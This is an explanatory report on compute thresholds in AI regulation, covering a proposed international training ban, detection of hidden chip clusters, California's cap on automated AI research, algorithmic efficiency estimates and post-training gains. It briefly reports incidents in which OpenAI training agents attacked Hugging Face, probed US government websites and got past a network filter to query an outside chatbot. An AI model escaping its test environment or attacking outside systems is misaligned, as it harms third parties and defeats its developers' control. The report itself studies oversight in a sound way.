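A single developer normally could not get a run above 10^24 FLOP approved, whatever evidence it presented, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The ban as a whole might end once researchers had solved problems of controlling AI reliably for years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and governments had strong protections against misuse. Scher and colleagues say this could take decades.

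### Finding a run that nobody declared

The agreement would rely on finding the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites, or register the sites where such clusters already were. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Monitors would track new chips from the factory, and inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were being used for.

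The table below compares how easily the drafters think authorities could find a hidden cluster with how long the cluster would take to reach the banned amount of compute, using the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier.

| Hidden chips | Prospect of finding them | Days to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | Probably easy to find | 3 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 |
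| 100 | May be quite difficult | 289 |

Clusters of 1,000 chips are the most worrying, because a country could hide one and break the ban within a month. The largest clusters are easy to see, but they would pass the threshold before inspectors could reach the site, so inspectors would have to know about them beforehand. The cutoff of 16 chips fits the ban better, since Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP even with fast, low-precision arithmetic.

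A developer might combine many small clusters over the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, but he thinks skilled opponents could evade the second measure. He also expects trouble with smuggled chips and with military data centres that governments will not open to rivals.

To help find hidden sites, the agreement would offer asylum to whistleblowers and allow inspections with access within 24 hours. Every member of the executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to consent to each inspection, so either country could refuse one at its own site. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which the agreement would allow both countries to use.

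Better instruments might reduce the need for inspectors, but they are years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 possible mechanisms. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but they do not show when one customer divides a run among several providers. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Power meters show a large load, but not whether the computers are training a model or simulating the climate.

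A counter inside each chip would be a more direct way to answer the question. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years to deploy it widely. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mostly on people at the sites or on switching the chips off.

### Cost, competition and power

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They reply that existing models could stay in service, and that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 10%, far above the risks governments tolerate from nuclear power. Their case depends heavily on that figure, which comes from surveys and personal estimates. Someone who believes the risk is a thousand times smaller could reasonably reject a ban lasting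 decades and still support inspections.

They agree that a country should not stop alone, and estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. A joint ban would avoid this problem if both governments wanted one, but the drafters conceded in 2025 that neither was worried enough and suggested starting with smaller steps towards openness. In September 2026, President Trump called proposals for a slowdown a "conspiracy" and continued to favour faster development in competition with China, according to CalMatters.

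The agreement would also give governments control over chips, knowledge of every sizeable training run and lists of AI researchers to interview. It would restrict research too, because better methods would let people build stronger models below the threshold. The drafters defend these powers by arguing that superintelligence built under present conditions might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That would happen only if someone built such a system and managed to control it, whereas the new surveillance would begin at once. To protect against abuse, the drafters suggest shared international control and narrow legal powers. These safeguards would matter all the more because the agreement is meant to last for decades.

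### California's limit on AI doing AI research

California's proposal of November 2026 would let the state cap the share of a company's computing power that AI systems use for AI research, rather than the size of a training run. The concern is recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

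Much of this work would not count as training compute. When an AI agent writes code, plans experiments and reads the results, it uses inference compute, which is the computation needed to run a finished model. A company could stay below every training threshold and still use thousands of chips to run such agents.

A cap on the share of chips used for automated research, however, would let larger companies do more of it. If the state set the cap at 10%, a company with 1 million chips could use 100,000 of them for automated research, while a company with 100,000 chips could use only 10,000. The larger company could also legally expand its automated research by buying more chips. A cap on the total amount of computing power used for automated research would correspond more closely to the danger.

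The state would decide when the risk had become unacceptable, using the companies' quarterly figures and the findings of independent evaluators. Each company would have to prove that it complied with the state's safety rules. If it could not, Wiblin explains, a court could bar it from further model development until it did. This is the part of the plan most likely to stop a training run, and it would apply regardless of the size of the company's next model.

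A company could hide automated research by calling it something else, and Wiblin warns that the law needs a definition that prevents this. Engineers use the same AI agents to repair ordinary software and to improve training code, and only the second task clearly falls under the cap. The evaluators would have access to staff and records, but Wiblin says too few people are qualified to examine every company in depth. Employees could help, and CalMatters reports that the recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former staff.

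Companies might also leave California or challenge the law in court. Wiblin doubts that they could move their researchers within months, and notes that the state can, within limits, regulate companies that do business there. He expects lawsuits over free speech, the state's reach beyond its borders and the fairness of the shutdown procedure. He argues for acting soon because AI systems might be doing almost all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027, after which progress could be two to 20 times as fast. This forecast comes from an advocate, but a cap that took effect after such an acceleration would be of little use.

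### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases for training

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in August. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until August 28.

On September 20, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. It also reported that OpenAI would resume training once confident in additional safeguards.

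OpenAI made these pauses because of what its agents had done, not because of the size of the runs. It decided for itself when to stop and what would be enough to start again. An outside authority would have had to rely on the company to learn of the incidents, and a less open competitor could have carried on.

In September 2026 OpenAI also said that safety cases should be required before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it for deployment in a particular context and traces it to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers development, including training and fine-tuning.

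A safety case for training would be a considerable change for OpenAI. The risk assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, apply to models it has deployed to outsiders and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. A safety case for training would have to come earlier and cover harm during the run. In reinforcement learning, a model may use tools and take many actions to earn rewards, so an agent that escapes its test environment can do damage weeks before training ends.

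Missing evidence is also less of a problem for reinforcement learning, because a pre-trained model already exists. Evaluators can test that model, study how earlier models behaved in similar environments, and try to break through the network controls. The agent that got past the filter in September exposed a weakness that testers could have looked for without knowing exactly what the finished model could do.

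A model improves during training, so safeguards that are adequate at the start may fail later. A useful safety case would therefore state the level of ability for which the safeguards are adequate, and the developer would have to stop the run and renew the case when the model reached that level. If the developer both wrote and approved the case, competitive pressure could easily affect the decision. An independent reviewer would need the power to refuse approval and a way to discover runs for which nobody had submitted a case, such as regular access to the company's computing records.

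There is less to examine before pre-training, when the developer can show only results from smaller models and forecasts from scaling laws. An authority could approve pre-training mainly on the basis of the developer's security, since a model that is only learning to predict text does not normally act on other computers. The authority could then leave the harder decision until reinforcement learning or internal use. Barnett's objection would still apply, because if the pre-trained model needed only a little more work to become catastrophically dangerous, its weights would already exist, and the authority would be trying to control copies instead of preventing a training run.

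## Falling compute for the same capability

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so over time, models with a given capability can fall below a fixed compute threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic said that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53 and the 2023 US executive order. It said that some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

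### What Anthropic disclosed and what it left out

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, posted the statement on X on December 4. backslashN (2026) started a discussion of the claim on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, quoted McCandlish's wording, which covered most of the year's Claude models, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

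IT之家, a Chinese technology site, gives a longer account of McCandlish's remarks in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, that some models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

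Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, repeated the figure the same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He was replying to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposed a different shared measure of progress, based on how well a model predicts text after pre-training.

McCandlish did not name the models, give their totals or explain how Anthropic counts compute, although backslashN reports a later clarification on X that the figure includes post-training. It is unclear whether Anthropic, like the EU, counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used to train larger parent models. A different counting method could put the same Claude model on the other side of a threshold.

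In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but had not released it. The company reportedly used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers. If Anthropic did something similar in 2026, a released model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could owe part of its ability to an unreleased model trained with far more than that.

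No outsider has checked the figure. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, without an independent technical way to verify them.

Anthropic is also a party to the debate. It had supported SB 53 and, since June 2026, had recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he concedes it doesn't know their figures. The disclosure makes Anthropic's engineers look good and supports Kaplan's case against relying on a pre-training measure. But McCandlish says it also gives competitors useful information, and that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. These drawbacks make the claim more credible, but it is still one company's statement about an unknown set of models.

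One of McCandlish's arguments is doubtful as reported. According to IT之家, he said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold. But OpenAI's agents carried out that attack, and McCandlish had said he lacked other developers' figures, so he may not have known whether the model fell below the threshold. SB 53 would probably have excluded the incident whatever the model's size, because it defines a critical incident narrowly.

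If the main claim is true, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" under SB 53, and the law does not require Anthropic to issue a transparency report for them. Company-wide duties would still apply if Anthropic had trained even one model above the law's threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably covers more of the models, but "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean that some fall below it too.

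### How researchers measure efficiency

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a developer needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a capability that took 3 × 10^25 a year earlier, efficiency has tripled, and the yearly efficiency factor, g, is 3.

Researchers cannot observe efficiency gains directly. They usually estimate how much additional compute alone should have improved models, and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods. Economists estimate productivity growth similarly, as the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. Any mistake in measuring compute or capability therefore affects the efficiency estimate. Better training data also counts as efficiency, even if a larger model used a lot of compute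 to produce it.

Suppose an analyst compares two equally capable models released a year apart, estimates that the older took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the newer 10^26, and concludes that g is 3. If the newer model actually took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, g is 12. Errors of this size are plausible when companies keep their figures secret. Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in low-precision arithmetic. Afterwards he reworked his estimate, assuming the true figure was a quarter of that.

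Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to pre-train a model to a set level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. Its main weakness is that it covers only pre-training, while developers have since made large gains in later stages. The estimate is therefore mainly of historical interest for a threshold that counts all training.

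Other methods have produced similar numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Ho's figure with two others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4. Gundlach and colleagues arrived at about 3 by tracking the prices of open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement is limited evidence, because Amodei's figure is a guess and Gundlach's relies on prices, which depend on the cost of running a model as well as on how it was made. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, so the rate may be different for frontier abilities.

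In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean that methods are not improving, while a factor of 50 would mean that a task needing 10^26 FLOP this year needs only 2 × 10^24 next year. The estimate's main weakness is that this range is too wide to help lawmakers much in predicting when a threshold will fail. Better data would help, and Cunningham and colleagues single out the lack of reliable compute figures for models released since 2024.

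Estimates also depend on what researchers count. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the whole training process, 3.5 and 10. The higher one comes from Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), part of a newsletter for informal opinions. It is more than three times his earlier figure for pre-training.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability. The paper combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which summarises results on several benchmarks. For each score, it identifies the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to show how fast the required compute was falling.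 A weighted average of the slopes gives a fall of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 60, or a halving every two months.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses subjectively chosen weights, and a few unusual models affect its average. In the LessWrong discussion, its author prefers the median, which is less sensitive to outliers. The lines for scores of 30, 35 and 40 imply factors of 16 to 26. A commenter called those rates reasonable, if perhaps slightly high.

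The data also leave out proprietary models whose compute nobody can estimate well. The author expects this to make the result too low in most cases. It can also make the result too high, because the first model on a line may have used far more compute than it needed, as xAI's Grok did. The next, more efficient model then makes the gain in efficiency look larger than it was. Benchmark scores can also mislead, because a small model trained to do well on a particular kind of test may match a larger model's score without matching its other abilities.

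The estimates near 3 and near 60 therefore measure different things. Ho's early work estimated how much pre-training methods had improved, while MIRI estimated how quickly the lowest known compute needed to reach a benchmark score was falling. A regulator worried about imitators needs something closer to MIRI's measure. The lower part of MIRI's range, around 16, is easier to defend than 60 because it depends less on the weights and the outliers.

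### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a developer first reaches some capability with C0 FLOP, and better methods then divide the required compute by g every year. After t years, another developer needs C0 / g^t FLOP to match it. A threshold T stops covering new models with that capability when the required amount has fallen to T:

C0 / g^t = T

Taking natural logarithms and solving for t gives the threshold's remaining life in years:

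t = ln(C0 / T) / ln(g)

The table applies this to three starting points. In the middle column, the first model took ten times the threshold.

| Yearly efficiency factor g | C0 = 2T | C0 = 10T | C0 = 20T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 2.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 6 | 5 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 16 | 3 months | 0.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |

The training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier examples is twice California's threshold and 20 times the EU's. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, new models as capable as that one could be trained below California's threshold after about five months and below the EU's after about 20 months.

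The formula uses the logarithm of g, so a large disagreement about g has a smaller effect on t. The estimates of g in the table differ by a factor of 20, but the lifetimes in each column differ by a factor of less than four. Lifetimes vary more across Epoch AI's full range. At g = 1, the compute needed for the capability never falls to the threshold, while at g = 50 and C0 = 10T it does so in about seven months.

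These lifetimes also show how long an authority has to prepare before other developers catch up. A notice about the first run warns officials that a new capability may be coming, and after t years other developers can reach it without reporting anything. Five months might be enough to write guidance for hospitals or power companies, but not to retrain workers.

The calculation assumes that g stays constant, but it may not. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of a surge in pre-training advances as soon as 2027. If g is 3 in the first year and 6 in the second, a threshold at a tenth of C0 lasts about 1.7 years instead of 2.1.

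Some evidence suggests that AI systems are not yet driving a runaway acceleration. According to the same report, OpenAI attributes its steep pre-training gains in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated what it would take for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power. In their model, each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at around 9%, even using a productivity figure they considered too high. They stress that the calculation is very rough and that the gain has been rising.

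Progress could also slow down. Some improvements work only once, such as filtering poor text out of the training data. Others have a limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

### Leaders and followers

The formula describes followers, who reach a capability after someone else has shown that it is possible. They may be able to use published methods, learn from the leader's outputs and avoid its mistakes. Epoch AI gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less training compute.

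A leader who wants a capability that nobody has yet may still need an enormous training run. Better methods let the leader get more capability from the same chips, and it can still use all of them. Suppose g is 6 and a leader trains with 2 × 10^26 FLOP two years in a row. The second model is as capable as one that would have taken 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP with the first year's methods. In the second year, a follower can match the first model with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the most capable model's training compute is still well above the threshold.

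The main argument that compute thresholds remain useful despite efficiency gains assumes that the greatest danger comes from the world's most capable model, and that this model comes from one of the largest training runs. If so, a threshold that covers those runs will still give notice of it. The threshold fails only for older capabilities that more and more developers can reproduce with less compute.

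Research on how efficiency varies with scale supports the reply. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes findings by Gundlach and colleagues that some of the most important new methods help large models much more than small ones. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grew as developers used more compute, and would have been much smaller without that increase. Analysts could mistake this growing advantage for a steady series of new inventions.

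According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team found that pre-training became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. Over three years, that adds up to a factor of 3.4 for a small run and nearly 16 for a large one. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula. If K is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, both in arbitrary units, then

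capability = min(A, K) × K

With A at 100, a run of 10 units produces a capability of 100 and a run of 100 units produces 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 benefits only runs larger than 100 units, because these two don't have enough compute to take advantage of it.

If followers could improve only at the small-scale rate of 1.5x a year, a threshold at a tenth of C0 would last 5.7 years. MIRI's data suggest that they catch up much faster, at least on benchmarks. This is probably because Gundlach's figures cover only pre-training, while followers can also train on a stronger model's answers or copy its post-training methods.

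The reply depends on leaders continuing to make their largest runs larger, which they do not always do. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported Epoch AI's view that OpenAI had used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. Following the trend of OpenAI's earlier models would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would need at least 200,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had meanwhile found cheaper ways to improve performance. Epoch AI's researchers expected pre-training compute to grow again with GPT-6.

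### Which effect the Claude models show

Taken literally, McCandlish's statement means that Anthropic sometimes led with models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, since a model that pushes the frontier is ahead of the others in some respect. If so, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP missed leaders as well as followers, and the reply about the largest runs does not answer this objection.

The statement could also be true if "most" of the year's models left out the strongest ones. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, took more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less, as possibly did Opus 5. He is guessing from prices, hardware and the curves that Kaplan published. If he is right, Anthropic's largest runs still produced its most capable models, and some of the smaller models may have advanced the frontier only briefly, or only at a given price.

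Outsiders would need Anthropic to publish the total training compute for each model, including any larger model that helped to train it, to check whether a model below 10^26 FLOP was ever more capable than every larger model in existence. Without those totals, the disclosure is good evidence that the threshold misses some very capable models, but weak evidence that it misses the most capable ones.

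Anthropic can afford larger runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and estimates that it is quadrupling every year. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Most of the money must therefore go elsewhere, such as to serving customers and running experiments.

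Developers use experiments to find more efficient methods, and the EU does not count these experiments towards its threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. A leading developer can therefore spend heavily on experiments, discover a better method, and then train a frontier model with a modest final run. A follower without such a budget has to wait until the method becomes public, leaks or is discovered independently.

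Large runs may also return soon. Nesov notes that Anthropic has delayed a pre-training run until January 2027, and he expects it to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If it does, the company will far exceed California's threshold, and the smaller models of 2026 may turn out to have come between two large runs. But a rule meant to give early warning would still have missed those smaller models.

### Cheaper training on hidden chips

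Efficiency is a more serious problem for proposals that would ban or restrict training, because they have to stop followers as well as leaders. The commenter backslashN considered Anthropic's figure very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter in the thread concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

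Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a secret project would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match its successors.

The table below shows how long a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take to train a model that requires 10^26 FLOP today, at the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier. A project that started now would take almost eight years.

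| Yearly efficiency factor g | Starting in one year | Starting in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 965 days | 322 days |
| 6 | 482 days | 80 days |
| 16 | 181 days | 11 days |
| 60 | 48 days | Less than a day |

Even at a factor of 3, waiting two years cuts the training time from eight years to less than one. The project would have to obtain the new methods, and a small cluster would gain less than the table suggests if Gundlach's findings apply to the project. Still, inspectors who can safely ignore a cluster of 1,000 chips today might, within two years, need to find clusters of that size.

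Barnett argues that a government that wants to keep the option of restraining AI would have to lower the training threshold as efficiency improves and monitor ever smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, he thinks compute-based rules would probably become unworkable. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method once it has spread.

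For this reason, he argues that governments would probably need to limit some research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. With a ban at 10^24 FLOP, and with the compute needed for a given capability falling by a factor of 6 each year, the formula gives about 2.6 years before developers could legally reproduce a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP. If limits on research reduced the factor to 2, it gives about 6.6 years. To enforce those limits, governments would have to keep track of researchers, some of whom might move to countries that refused to cooperate. Barnett adds that such controls would work far less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

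## Capability added after the counted training

More efficient training reduces the compute a developer needs for a given model. Developers can also improve a model after pre-training, often using little or no compute that counts toward a threshold. Even an accurate estimate of compute made before training can therefore be a very poor guide to what the model will be able to do a year later.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and then improves it with a method that uses 1% as much compute. The counted total rises only to 2.02 × 10^25 FLOP. If the method improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, the model performs like one trained with 10^26 FLOP. This factor of five is the method's compute-equivalent gain. In the EU, the developer would have to notify the Commission with or without the improvement, but the compute figure in the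 notice would be typical of a much weaker model. In California, the counted total would be about a fifth of the threshold.

Later capability comes from four main sources, and the rules treat them differently.

| Source of capability | 2023 US order and proposed rule | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Counts as training, but unclear whether developers add it to pre-training | Counts | Counts |
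| Distillation from a stronger model | Student's training counts; no mention of the teacher's | Student's training and private data generation count; teacher's training does not | Student's training counts; no mention of the teacher's |
| Tools and supporting software | Only any extra training counts | Only any extra training counts | Only any extra training counts |
| Inference compute | Does not count | Counts only when it produces private training data | Does not count |

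### How researchers measure the gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic estimate of these gains. A 10% better score in mathematics is hard to compare with a 10% better score in general knowledge, so they converted both into training compute. They start with the score of a model trained with compute C and then take its score with the improvement added. Finally, they estimate the compute, C′, that the plain model would have needed to reach the higher score:

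compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The estimates come from published results, not new experiments. Those results rarely included the exact comparison needed, so the estimates are often minimums. For example, Toolformer is a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, but beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. On those tests, the tools improved performance by at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

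The table shows some of their other estimates. It gives the extra training compute as a share of the original training compute, and the last column compares the computation per answer with that of the plain model.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | About 9 or more on some tests | None | 10 times |
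| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Running the model as an agent that plans, tests and revises | Over 10 in coding | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

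Most of the methods gave a gain above 5 and some gave more than 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Only a few companies can afford to pre-train a frontier model, but many more can afford these improvements. An outside company that uses 1% of the original compute is also far below the one-third cutoff at which the European Commission would normally treat it as a new provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the underlying question is whether the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change that uses little compute could still be significant, so the cutoff is a poor guide to significance.

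The individual estimates are rough. Researchers tend to publish tests on which their method does well, and some of the models compared differ in more than compute. A figure can also be high because extra training barely helps on a particular test. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human instructions and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, the skill its training rewarded, but no gain on many other language tests.

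The model in the opening example would therefore match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP only at the tasks the method improves. An official also cannot multiply the gains from different methods to get their combined effect. Two methods with a gain of 5 each would give a combined gain of 25 if they worked independently, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when developers combine methods for the same task. They found too few studies to measure this.

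### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning model", which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies Davidson and colleagues' measure to this method. Epoch's researchers fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models. From it they estimated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on a set of very difficult science questions. The reasoning models they studied had probably needed less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

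Anthropic's move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought a similar estimated gain, with a central estimate of a factor of about 10 and a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training and longer thinking at the time of use contributed roughly equally, which means a factor of about 3.2 each because the two multiply. The estimate assumes that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

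Reasoning training helps with a wider range of tasks than most of the methods in the 2023 survey, but about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in subjects such as mathematics, where software can check an answer and reward it automatically. Models hardly improved at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken.

These gains changed where OpenAI used its compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this shift is why GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The new methods let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million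 on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million.

With the same proportions, the developer could replace the run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP used in earlier examples with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of post-training, a total of 2.2 × 10^25. This would move the run from above California's threshold to far below it, though it would still be above the EU's. Both rules include the reinforcement learning correctly, but they count every operation equally, even though an operation spent on reinforcement learning improved the model much more than one spent on pre-training.

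OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models take longer to run through reinforcement learning exercises and competitors were ahead in coding. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. None of the thresholds covers that total.

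The saving may be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, the 2 × 10^24 FLOP of post-training above would equal the pre-training after four months and reach 2 × 10^26 after eight. Growth would then have to slow, since post-training would take up most of the budget. A rule that counts reinforcement learning would cover such a model, but if the developer had extended the training after seeing good results, the rule might apply only near the end of development.

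The proposed US rule might have missed capability added after pre-training. Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters* quotes the rule as applying to "any AI model training run" above the threshold, so a company could have treated pre-training and reinforcement learning as separate runs.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Microsoft's Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, shows how much distillation can add. Training it on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took about 2.5% of the compute spent on its pre-training. Davidson and colleagues found that Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, although they estimate that ChatGPT took ten times as much compute to train. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training compute, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 24.

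Training a small model on worked reasoning can have a larger effect than training it on ordinary answers. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), on open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning beat a 14-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary answers. Models trained only on mathematical reasoning did even better at mathematics, with 300,000 examples instead of 1.3 million, but the smaller of these models fell well behind on general tasks.

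The EU's compute total for a distilled model leaves out the teacher's training. For the separate question of whether a model is general-purpose at all, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives a stricter reading, in which a developer includes the original model's compute when assessing a distilled version. If the Commission took the same approach at 10^25 FLOP, any model distilled from a teacher above the threshold would need its own notice.

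Distillation needs a stronger teacher, so it cannot produce the most capable model in the world. Some authority may already have received notice of the teacher, but the notice does not identify who will train students from it. A student may belong to another company in another country.

### Tools and supporting software

Software around a model can give it a memory, let it search the web, run the code it writes, or divide a task among several copies of it. Adding this software doesn't change the model's parameters, so it takes no training compute. Davidson and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-3.5 inside an agent program outperformed GPT-4 with basic prompting on a coding test, even though GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train.

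Sometimes the software makes a new kind of task possible. In 2023 researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and built an agent that planned chemical experiments and synthesised several substances. A compute-equivalent gain is undefined here, because no amount of training compute would let a language model carry out the experiments without the equipment.

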